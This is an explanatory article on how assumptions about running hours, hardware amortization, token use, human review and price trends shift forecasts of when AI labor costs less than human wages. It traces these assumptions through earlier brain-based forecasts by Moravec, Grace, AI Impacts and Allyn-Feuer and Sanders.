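# How running hours, copying and cost spreading change forecasts of when AI labor becomes economical

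## How is the hourly cost of an AI worker calculated?

AI labor is work done by AI systems that a firm would otherwise pay a person to do. Companies already sell access to language models that write code, draft reports and answer customers, and economists and forecasters try to estimate when such systems will cost less than the people who now do this work. For that they need an hourly cost of AI work to compare with an hourly wage. An AI system's costs include buying chips, electricity, developing the model and paying whoever checks the output, and converting these into an hourly figure takes several assumptions. Two careful people who agree on all of these costs can still reach hourly figures that differ by a factor of four or more.

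### What counts as an hour of work

Training produces a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Inference is running the model to get output. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge by the million tokens. An operator can load the same weights onto many machines at once, and each running instance is called a copy. A company that wants a thousand more copies needs more chips, but it does not have to develop the model again.

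A copy of an AI rarely works at a person's pace, so its running time is a poor measure of how much work it does. The usual alternative is the human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of work a competent person does in one hour, however long the AI takes. If a copy takes six minutes to do a job that would take that person an hour, it has produced one human-equivalent hour. Running hours and human-equivalent hours are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor by mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this figure doesn't measure how many human-equivalent hours the agents produced.

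### What a chip costs per hour

The largest bill usually comes first, when someone buys the hardware. Spreading an upfront cost over the work it pays for is amortization. Simply dividing the price by the years of service gives too low a figure, because the owner either borrowed the money or could have earned a return on it elsewhere. The standard formula gives the equal yearly payment that repays a price P over a life of L years with a cost of capital r:

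yearly capital cost = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

For a hypothetical chip that costs $50,000 installed, lasts five years and has to earn 10% a year, the formula gives an annual cost of about $13,190. Dividing the price by five years would give $10,000, so the cost of capital adds almost a third. The assumed price is close to real ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, put the full cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at about $3.9 million, or roughly $54,000 a chip.

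The hourly capital cost depends on how many hours the chip works. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. The share of the year in which a system does useful work is its duty cycle. With the same chip and yearly payment, the capital cost is $1.51 an hour if the chip works all 8,760 hours, $3.01 if it works half of them, and $6.59 if it works an employee's 2,000.

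The owner also pays for power and upkeep. According to SemiAnalysis, a GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts. The research group Epoch AI, in its cost model of a large American data center, assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 14% extra electricity for cooling and other overheads. On these figures, electricity costs about 11 cents for each hour the chip runs. For upkeep, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) allows 3% of the purchase price a year, here $1,500, which the owner owes whether or not the chip is busy.

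| Hours worked per year | Capital | Upkeep | Power | Total per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 | $1.51 | $0.17 | $0.11 | $1.79 |
| 4,380 | $3.01 | $0.34 | $0.11 | $3.47 |
| 2,000 | $6.59 | $0.75 | $0.11 | $7.46 |

Differences of a cent are due to rounding, and the table leaves out the power that an idle chip draws. Electricity is a small part of the cost even for a chip that runs all the time. Nearly all the other costs are fixed for the year, so halving the hours a chip runs nearly doubles its cost per hour of use.

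The example leaves out the building, land, taxes and staff. Epoch AI's model includes them, which gives a total of $8.5 billion a year for a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. The model uses the same capital formula, with a yearly payment of 24% of the price for servers and 13% for the building, which lasts longer. The total depends heavily on L, the lifetime of the computing equipment. It is about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

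These choices are not always clear from published figures. Zhuang and colleagues calculate that an A800, an older Nvidia chip, costs its owner $0.79 an hour. Their formula includes idle time, which they set to zero as a baseline, but omits the cost of capital. A 10% cost of capital would raise the depreciation part from $0.64 to $0.78. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) prices a system of eight Nvidia B300 chips at $1.013 million over five years, including running costs, or $0.38 a minute. That is about $2.90 per chip-hour, but only if the system is working every minute of the five years. At 2,000 hours a year, the same total would come to more than $12 per chip-hour, though the system would use less electricity. The paper does warn that the cost per token rises when use is low.

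### From chip-hours to human-equivalent hours

The next quantity is the number of chip-hours that one human-equivalent hour takes. It depends on how many tokens the work needs and how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, gives the conversion for the second part:

cost per million tokens = chip price per hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second achieved)

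The word "achieved" matters because a chip can be switched on all day and still use little of its speed, for instance when few requests arrive together. On one pair of chips, Patil measured $15.25 per million tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at twenty-five. Hardware utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip uses while running. It is separate from the duty cycle, and a calculation needs to include each once. The duty cycle determines how many hours share the yearly bill, while hardware utilization affects how many tokens the chip produces in each of those hours.

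The number of tokens the work needs is much less certain. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It converted the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, into some 30,000 tokens an hour. It also looked at software tasks that take a person an hour, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or roughly 3 to 30 times as many.

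Epoch AI's middle estimate was that hardware equal to about 480,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity) could do the daily work of 7 million people. Epoch AI assumed hardware utilization of 5% to 30%. The estimate works out to about fifteen workers per chip, based on chips running 24 hours a day and people working eight. Hour for hour, one chip does the work of about five people, so a human-equivalent hour takes about 0.2 chip-hours. A figure for "chips per worker" can therefore depend on an unstated assumption about running hours. Epoch AI's 90% interval ran from 400,000 workers to around 300 million, or from 3.6 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour down to 0.005.

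A single hourly price may also not fit every task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared people and AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed around 16 hours for each 1% of speed gained, which METR (2026) priced at $150 an hour, or $2,400. Agents could match what people achieve for the same money only up to a budget of at most $3,000, and zero for some models. Beyond that budget, more spending on agents bought less improvement than spending on people. An hourly price for AI labor therefore holds for a certain kind and size of task, and using it to estimate the cost of a whole project is risky. In most of METR's runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was computing time for the agents' experiments, so an estimate for this sort of research that covers only the model's tokens leaves out most of the cost.

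### Development and review

Developing the model is a fixed cost shared by all its copies. This cost includes more than the final training run, which produces the released weights. Epoch AI finds that the final run made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. The development cost per hour depends almost entirely on how much work the model does before a better one replaces it. In a hypothetical example, a development cost of $1 billion adds $100 to each human-equivalent hour if the model does 10 million hours of work, and $1 if it does 1 billion hours.

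An estimate of the long-run price needs to include this share of the development cost, because a developer whose prices never recover that cost will struggle to pay for the next model. The share can be left out when estimating the lowest price anyone might charge this month. Once the developer has spent the money, running one more copy costs only the inference, and a price just above that is better than leaving the chips idle.

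Unlike the costs discussed so far, human review is paid in wages, which do not fall when chips get cheaper. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI researchers on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, shows how large this cost can be. The average task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 did it 474 times more cheaply, at about 11 cents per human-equivalent hour against $54 for the expert. A second calculation included an expert who checked each result, at $86 a task, and redid the task whenever the model's version was not the better one, which was the case 61% of the time. This reduced the saving to a factor of 1.18. Per human-equivalent hour, the model cost roughly 11 cents, the review $13 and the redoing $33, so the factor would still have been 1.18 if GPT-5 had been free. Letting the expert ask the model again until a result passed raised the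 factor to 1.63.

This accounting slightly overstates the cost of using the model, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, because an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and newer models fail less often, so the $33 should have fallen considerably, and the $13 by less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that review time alone limits the speed-up in this workflow to 3.6 times, however good the model's drafts are.

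Lijo calculates that a firm should stop checking drafts once the share that are faulty falls below a certain threshold. This threshold is the average time it takes to find a fault, divided by the extra time lost when a fault is missed instead of being repaired immediately. If finding a fault takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and a missed fault takes up 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a model is that reliable, a firm would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a fault. Supervision still seems to be normal for long tasks, even among heavy users. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks its agents had completed successfully over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours.

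All the parts now fit into one line:

cost of a human-equivalent hour = q · ((A + M) / h + e) + D / N + R

A is the yearly capital cost of a chip, M its yearly upkeep, h the hours it runs in a year and e the power it uses per hour. The variable q is the number of chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, which is also the number of chips that must run to match one person's speed. D is the development cost, N the human-equivalent hours over which the developer spreads it, and R the pay for review and correction per human-equivalent hour.

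The number of hours a chip runs each year affects the hourly cost much more when the work needs a lot of computing than when most of the cost is people's time. Suppose the formula uses the illustrative chip, $1 for development, $13 for review, and a reviewer who accepts everything. At 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, cutting the chip's running time from 8,760 hours a year to 2,000 raises the total from about $14 to about $15. At 3.6 chip-hours, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, the same cut raises it from about $20 to about $41.

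### When the cost meets the wage

A firm that only minimises cost gives a task to AI when the total cost of doing so is no higher than the wage. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses this rule by comparing the cost of computing, including retries, with human pay. If each human-equivalent hour of AI output requires a fraction v of an hour of paid review, computing can cost at most (1 − v) times the wage. In GDPval, review cost 24% of the expert's pay, so computing could cost up to 76% of it, provided nothing needed redoing. The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by what a person would be paid for it. AI breaks even at a ratio of 1 if no review is needed, and at a lower ratio if it is.

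The break-even date is the date at which a human-equivalent hour of AI labor first costs no more than the human wage. Suppose the hour costs C today, the wage is W, and the cost falls by a factor f each year. After T years the cost is C / f^T, and setting this equal to W gives

T = ln(C / W) / ln f

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used the same formula, in terms of computing power per dollar, to estimate when hardware would match the human brain at human cost. If someone now changes an assumption so that the cost is k times higher, the date moves by

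ln k / ln f years

How far an assumption moves the date depends only on the factor by which it multiplies the cost and on how fast costs fall. Today's cost and the wage don't affect the size of the shift.

AI Impacts took human pay as roughly $100 an hour and calculated that hardware lasting three years could cost $2.6 million and still compete. That budget counts every hour in the three years, including nights and weekends. If the hardware did useful work only for the 2,000 hours of an employee's year, the budget would be $600,000, and k would be 4.38. AI Impacts assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows by between 16% and 78% a year. At 16%, the factor of 4.38 delays the date when AI labor becomes economical by ten years. At 78%, the delay is a little over two and a half years. If costs fell tenfold each year, it would be less than eight months. The same assumption about working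 hours therefore changes the forecast less when costs fall faster.

The shift formula is exact only if k multiplies the whole cost and the whole cost falls at the rate f. For running hours, this is nearly true of hardware costs. In the example above, the total per chip-hour rose by a factor of 4.2 instead of 4.38 because power does not depend on idle time. Review departs further from the formula because it lowers the target from the wage to (1 − v) times the wage. With v at 24%, this is equivalent to a k of 1.31, which delays break-even by about six weeks if computing costs fall tenfold a year and by nearly two years if they fall at AI Impacts' slowest rate. The delay grows without limit as v approaches 1, and if checking an hour of AI work takes an hour, AI labor never breaks even, however far chip prices fall.

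### Owners of chips and buyers of tokens

Much confusion about these assumptions comes from mixing up the chip owner's costs with the token buyer's. The owner pays for idle hours, hardware depreciation and capital. The buyer pays only for the tokens it uses and sees only their price. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's price was 20% below its predecessor's. A customer cannot tell from this whether OpenAI's chips had become cheaper or busier, or whether the company had accepted a thinner margin, but the reason does not affect the customer's own decision.

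Epoch AI compares GPT-5 with a software engineer from the buyer's side. It multiplies 100,000 to 1 million tokens by $10 per million to get $1 to $10, against $50 to $100 for an hour of the engineer's time. The calculation rightly omits the duty cycle, the share of hours the system is in use, because the buyer pays only for tokens. An accounting firm that sends requests only in office hours pays nothing at night, when the same chips can serve someone else. The seller bears the cost of any remaining idle time and has presumably included it in the price. A forecaster who scales up a token price because the system works only 2,000 hours a year counts the idle time twice.

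How closely the price follows the owner's cost depends on competition. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared prices for Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, with the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour. The larger model sold for 90 cents per million tokens, which would rent one chip for 27 minutes. Both models it examined appeared to sell for less than twice the cost of renting the chips needed to run them. The sellers of Llama 3 had no development cost to recover, and anyone with chips could compete with them. The developer of a closed model can more easily charge a higher markup because others can't sell the same model. Rents can also be well above an owner's costs. Zhuang and colleagues compared their $0.79 for an owned A800 with $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable capacity from cloud companies, but part of that gap covers servers, networking and staff,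 which the $0.79 leaves out.

A firm that rents chips by the hour to run a model doesn't bear the loss in value as the hardware ages, but it pays for every rented hour, whether or not the chips are busy. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) compares this with paying by the token. A customer who pays by the token has no infrastructure cost, while a firm that runs its own model has no token cost but pays for chips. The number of chips is the number needed to hold one copy of the model times the number of copies needed to meet demand, and both must be whole numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory and so at least two 80-gigabyte chips. A firm with only enough work to fill a tenth of that copy's time must still rent both chips, so its cost per human-equivalent hour is ten times what it would be at full load.

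The relevant figure for forecasting when an ordinary firm would switch from staff to AI is therefore the price the firm would pay plus the cost of review. Running hours and chip life affect that date indirectly, because they help determine the lowest price owners can charge and stay in business. Competition determines how close the actual price gets to that minimum.

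## How did earlier forecasts turn computer prices into dates?

Before AI systems could do paid work, forecasters had no token prices or task costs to compare with wages, so they based their forecasts on the human brain. They estimated how many operations a second a brain performs, looked up the price of a computer that fast, and projected the year when that price would fall to what a buyer might pay. What a buyer would pay depends on how long the machine lasts and how many hours it works, but forecasters seldom stated both.

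### A thousand dollars or a million

Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to match it. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it beat Garry Kasparov. This is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

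The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this speed and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought nobody would use one to do the work of one person, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they were cheaper than people. He suggested about $1,000 as the price of such a machine's "brain". Based on the price trends of the time, he expected fast enough computers to reach that price in the 2020s.

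In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Katja Grace (2015) calculated that a $1,000 machine doing useful work 40 hours a week for a few years would cost $0.16 an hour (which matches three years, or 6,240 hours). A machine that can do a person's job could earn at least several hundred times that, so Grace expected someone to build one by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. Her limit was a thousand times higher than Moravec's, and with prices falling tenfold every four years, hardware reaches it 12 years sooner. The whole difference comes from what each thought a buyer would pay, since they did not disagree about the brain or the price of computers.

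Grace's own limit of $1 million assumes that the computer runs nearly all the time. In a footnote, she derived it from a computer that lasts three years and replaces a person paid around $50 an hour. At $50 for every hour of three years, the total is $1.3 million, but at 40 hours a week it is only $312,000. So Grace used a working week to show that Moravec's limit was too low, but something close to continuous running to set her own. If both calculations use a 40-hour week, the gap between the dates the two limits give shrinks from 12 years to ten. Her criticism still holds, because $312,000 is also far above Moravec's $1,000.

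Moravec's earlier forecasts show the same effect. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach human-level computing power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s no such project was in sight, so he assumed a supercomputer and a wait of about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he assumed a $10,000 computer and arrived at 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he assumed a $1,000 computer and arrived at about 2030. His estimate of the computing needed to match a brain also rose a hundredfold, from 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. In 1974 he had found that the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, the higher requirement adds ten years to the original forecast of 1984, and cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds about 32 more, which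 gives 2026.

Moravec defended a low price limit in an exchange of comments on the 1998 article. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why AI should improve at the pace of hardware when many researchers believed that a lack of knowledge held their programs back. Moravec replied with a small model in which the cost of computing halves every year and a workstation costing $100,000 a year reaches human level in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each could get there in year 14, but the result might have no buyers for several years because few uses are worth $10 million a year. He was right that the first human-level machine and the first affordable one can be years apart. Still, the model's limit of $100,000 a year is far higher than the price of a $1,000 brain, and is roughly what he assumed a researcher costs.

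### Pricing a brain by the hour

Grace also put an hourly price on several estimates of the brain's computing power. She measured speed in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), and Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS came to about 3 × 10^13 FLOPS. She took the hardware price from AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*, which found that the cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOPS. Spread over three years, that is roughly a ten-trillionth of a dollar for one FLOPS for one hour. This counts all 26,280 hours in three years, so every hourly price below assumes a machine that runs continuously.

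The other estimates were much higher. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10^16 calculations a second. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to copy a particular brain in software, which depends on how much biological detail the copy must include. Participants in the authors' workshop thought three levels of detail were most plausible: a network of spiking neurons, which needs 10^18 FLOPS; the cells' electrical behavior, which needs 10^22; and their electrical behavior and chemistry together, which need 10^25.

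| Estimate | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour, prices falling tenfold every 4 years | Same, every 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 | before 2015 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2051 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behavior | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2099 |
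| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2135 |

The first four columns are Grace's figures. The prices range from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, which spreads the dates over 46 years at her rate of price decline. Running hours affect the dates much less. If the hardware ran 2,000 hours a year, each price would be 4.38 times higher and each date in the fourth column would be about two and a half years later.

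The last column applies a slower price trend, which changes the dates far more. Grace's rate of tenfold every four years agrees with a long-run table in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, but AI Impacts found that table dubious because it was missing many citations and its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any price they could find. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold only about every 12 years. At that pace, the thousandfold gap between Moravec's limit and Grace's corresponds to 36 years instead of 12.

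Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level of detail, using both the price trend of supercomputers and that of ordinary computers. For spiking neurons, the supercomputer trend gave 2019 and the ordinary computer trend gave 2042. For the most detailed level, the dates were 2044 and 2087. The brain and the budget are the same in both estimates, so the choice of price trend alone accounts for a difference of 23 to 43 years.

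Grace's prices also cover only buying the hardware. Renting the same computing in 2015 cost about $160 per billion FLOPS over three years, around fifty times more. AI Impacts thought costs such as power and premises explained part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The rental price may be more relevant for forecasting when a firm would switch to AI labor. At that price, the computing Moravec estimated would match a human brain would have cost about $180 an hour in 2015, and it would have fallen to $100 an hour in 2016 instead of 2009.

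Kurzweil's own dates, like Moravec's, use a fixed purchase price. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives 2023 as the year when $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain, and 2037 as the year when one cent does. These dates imply a tenfold price fall every 2.8 years. His better-known date of 2045, for a technological "singularity", is a different kind of forecast and does not involve wages. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it appears to combine the hardware trend with a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society.

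### The $2.6 million computer

By 2017, AI Impacts had made a more explicit calculation. It estimated the brain's speed from how fast information moves through it, using a benchmark that measures the same thing in computers, and got between 10^16 and 34 × 10^16 FLOPS. Hardware that replaced a person at $100 an hour for three years could cost $2.6 million, so it would match a brain at human cost once a dollar bought between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOPS. In 2017 a dollar bought between 0.3 billion and 30 billion, depending on the source.

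At the slowest growth rate AI Impacts considered, 16% a year, the crossing fell between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. After combining full probability distributions, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that it had already happened, 45% that it would happen by 2040, and 25% that it would come later.

As the previous section showed, the $2.6 million figure assumes that the computer runs continuously. Running it for only an employee's 2,000 hours a year would cut the figure to $600,000 and, at 16% growth, delay the crossing by about ten years. That delay would move the whole window from 2003–2058 to 2013–2068 and lower the 30% chance that the crossing had already happened. If prices instead fall tenfold every ten years, the faster end of the trend that AI Impacts saw in recent prices, the delay would be 6.4 years.

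A longer hardware life instead makes the date earlier. Six years of continuous work at $100 an hour would justify paying $5.3 million for the hardware, which brings the date forward by 4.7 years at the slowest growth rate and 1.2 years at the fastest. This overstates the gain because later earnings are worth less. With a 10% cost of capital, the justified price is $2.2 million for three years of work and $3.8 million for six, so the gain at the slowest growth rate falls from 4.7 years to 3.8.

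All these shifts are small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate. At 16% growth, the range for the brain's speed moves the date by up to 24 years, and the range for the price of computing in 2017 moves it by up to 31. AI Impacts could have halved its assumed running hours without much effect on its conclusions, which may be why it left that assumption implicit.

### A bar of $25 an hour

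Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* but were much more pessimistic. They wrote for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which asked how likely it was that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. The least likely condition, at 16%, was that running the AI would cost under $25 per human-equivalent hour.

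They set the bar above what 90% of workers earn, so that their argument wouldn't rest on a technicality about cost. But the $25 had to cover inference, robot bodies and a share of the training cost. In one successful scenario they sketched, each cost about $8. They were fairly unconcerned about training, since even an AI pharmacist would work enough hours to pay for it, but the cost of inference was a problem.

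Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of the computing needed on work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who counted about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each firing about once a second, and allowed one operation per firing. They multiplied her figure by 1,000 because researchers in one experiment had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behavior of a single real one. They then multiplied by 100 because a neuron has about 100 chances to fire each second, even though it usually doesn't. Their result, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS, was near the top of the range that Joseph Carlsmith had found in a review of several methods.

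They assumed that an H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOPS. The lowest rental price they found was $4.76 an hour. They thought this could fall by about half, but never below about $1, which they estimated as the hourly cost of the chip and its electricity over five years. They settled on $2.50. A human-equivalent AI would then need between 100,000 and a million H100s and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

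The $1 floor also depends on running hours. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put an H100's price at $30,000 to $40,000 and its electricity at about 10 cents an hour. Over five years of continuous use, the total comes to 78 cents to $1.01 an hour, excluding the cost of capital. At 2,000 hours a year, it would be $3.10 to $4.10 an hour, which is more than the hourly price of $2.50 they assumed.

They used a grid to get from these figures to 16%. The rows were ten possible computing needs, from 10^16 FLOPS or less to 10^25 or more, each with a probability of 10%. The columns were possible improvements in computing per dollar by 2043, with a 50% chance of about tenfold and a 40% chance of about a hundredfold. These improvements were in line with the recent trend of about 27% a year, which gives a factor of 38 over 15 years. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that cost less than $25 an hour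 gives 16%.

The grid moves in tenfold steps, so changing the price of a chip affects the results unevenly. Several combinations, such as a need of 10^17 FLOPS with a tenfold improvement, come out at almost exactly $25, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted these as failures. If they had used their $1 floor instead of $2.50, these combinations would have cost $10, raising the 16% to about a quarter and the final 0.4% to about 0.6%. Using $4.76, or running the chips only 2,000 hours a year, would have changed nothing, because nearly all the combinations they counted as successes cost $2.50 or less and would have stayed well under $25.

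Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to the estimate of computing needs in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a neuron does as much computing as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed, then AI systems that match people at a task with far less computing must already be much more efficient than biology. For example, if driving takes a tenth of a brain and AI software becomes a thousand times more efficient than the brain, a self-driving car would still need 10^16 FLOPS on the essay's figures. Existing cars used more like 10^14, so their failure up to 2023, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat as evidence that good algorithms are missing, would be unsurprising even with perfect algorithms.

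Christiano also objected to the multiplication. Many of the ten conditions, such as the absence of a war over Taiwan, make cheap AI easier to achieve but aren't strictly necessary. He thought such factors should be added up, so that unexpectedly good software could make up for expensive chips.

Sanders replied that they had used the brain only as a starting point, with a very wide range around it. They did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, or that it would struggle to outdo the brain. He added that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and that the probability for war covered only wars severe enough to delay AI past 2043. He thought the main disagreement was about how quickly AI would speed up its own development, and Christiano agreed.

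The reply answers the criticism that the essay requires a brain simulation. It defends the estimate itself less well, because the brain figure still determined the center of the wide range. The essay gave a 50% probability that the computing needed would be 10^21 FLOPS or more, which would have been unaffordable on any chip it treated as likely.

### Which input was furthest off

AI systems now do some of this work, so we can compare the forecasts with actual costs. Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-5 is 0.2 H100-hours per human-equivalent hour, or about 2 × 10^14 FLOPS at the chip speed Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for the brain is 500,000 to 5 million times higher. In money, their estimate is $250,000 an hour or more, while Epoch AI calculated $1 to $10 from token prices.

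At their rate of hardware improvement, 27% a year, a factor of 500,000 shifts the date by 55 years. Their full range of chip prices, from $1 to $4.76, shifts it by six and a half years, and the difference between continuous running and 2,000 hours a year shifts it by about six. The computing needed per hour of work was by far the largest source of error. Even their lower estimate of it is nearly 30,000 times the top of Epoch AI's wide interval, 3.6 chip-hours.

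This comparison is a little unfair to the essay, because Epoch AI's figure covers computer tasks that GPT-5 could handle, while the essay's forecast covered nearly all work, including physical work. A cheap hour of programming therefore doesn't show that AI has met the essay's condition. The essay also gave a 10% chance that AI would need 10^16 FLOPS or less, the range these tasks have fallen in, and said that if cheap AI came by 2043, it would almost certainly be because AI needed far less computing than a brain.

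Brain-based figures may still be reasonable for emulating a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to five times human speed. Each hour of the emulated person's time would therefore cost at least $4,000. AI labor turned out cheaper because language models do the work without reproducing a brain.

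Price trends were the second-largest problem, at least for Kurzweil. In 2023, at the prices Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOPS of H100 computing power, 300 to 400 times less than he had projected. If computing power per dollar grew 27% a year, closing that gap would take about 24 years. Moravec's forecast was much closer. He projected 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 by about 2030, and hardware was already within a factor of four of that in 2023, although the H100's low-precision operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions he had in mind.

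Moravec's estimate of the computing needed also falls inside Epoch AI's interval. If the computing estimate and price trend, which were both about right, are combined with Grace's more realistic view of what buyers would pay, AI labor should have become economical in about 2009. It didn't, because nobody had the software, a problem Hanson had suggested in his question about knowledge. Moravec's date of the 2020s looks good today partly because his $1,000 limit was too strict, which made his date later by about as long as the software took to arrive.

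## Does running around the clock make AI labor cheaper?

Running around the clock lowers the hourly cost of labor only for someone who has paid a fixed sum for the year, as the owner of a chip has. For the example chip in the first section, continuous running cut the owner's cost from $7.46 to $1.79 an hour. To get that full saving, the owner needs paying work for the chip in every hour of the year. AI labor is often credited with a 4.4-fold advantage over staff because a chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while an employee works 2,000. But an employer pays nothing for the other 6,760 hours of an hourly worker's year, so the chip's extra hours don't by themselves make an hour of work cheaper.

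### Powered on, busy and fully used

Forecasts tend to merge three quantities: the hours a chip is powered on, the hours it has paid work to do, and its hardware utilization while working. A data-center chip is usually powered on nearly all year, but h in the cost formula should count only the hours with paid work. Epoch AI puts hardware utilization between 5% and 30%, a sixfold range based partly on its own estimates for two openly available models. The utilization figure a forecast assumes can therefore change the cost of a token by more than the choice between 2,000 and 8,760 hours.

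A chip can have low utilization and still have no spare time for its owner to sell. For each token, it has to read the model's weights and the conversation so far from memory, and in long conversations this can take longer than the arithmetic. A chip at 20% of its peak arithmetic speed may therefore be going as fast as its memory allows.

Published utilization figures often mix the two effects. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real traffic on eight chips running a small model and measured average compute utilization of 18.9%. That average already includes idle time, so a forecaster who multiplied it by a duty cycle would count the idle time twice.

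### Why chips wait for work

Demand for AI follows its users' daily schedules. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.1 billion requests to a commercial platform with over 300,000 users. Total demand rose and then fell over the year, but traffic was always lower overnight and at weekends. A seller that promises quick answers has to keep enough chips for the busy hours, and those chips are used less the rest of the time.

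How much capacity this leaves idle depends on how short a peak the seller prepares for. In a day of Microsoft traffic studied by Gao and colleagues, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. Within one five-minute window, the busiest second had 4.22 times the window's average. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own servers. Over 24 hours in February 2025, inference used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, or 82% of the peak.

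| Capacity the seller keeps | Equivalent full hours per year | Advantage over 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the average load | 8,760 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek's peak number of servers | 7,145 | 3.6 |
| Enough for the busiest minute (1.7 times average) | 5,153 | 2.6 |
| Enough for the busiest second (4.22 times average) | 2,076 | 1.0 |

A seller that had enough chips to meet every one-second burst of demand without delay would get little more use from them than an office gets from its staff. Few sellers need that many, because most requests can wait a moment. The DeepSeek row probably overstates chip use, since it counts the servers assigned to inference and not how busy each one was.

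*C2CServe* (2026) describes three weeks of traffic to 89 models at Alibaba, where one model's peak often fell in another's quiet period. A company that sells many models can therefore keep its chips busier than a firm that owns chips for a single model.

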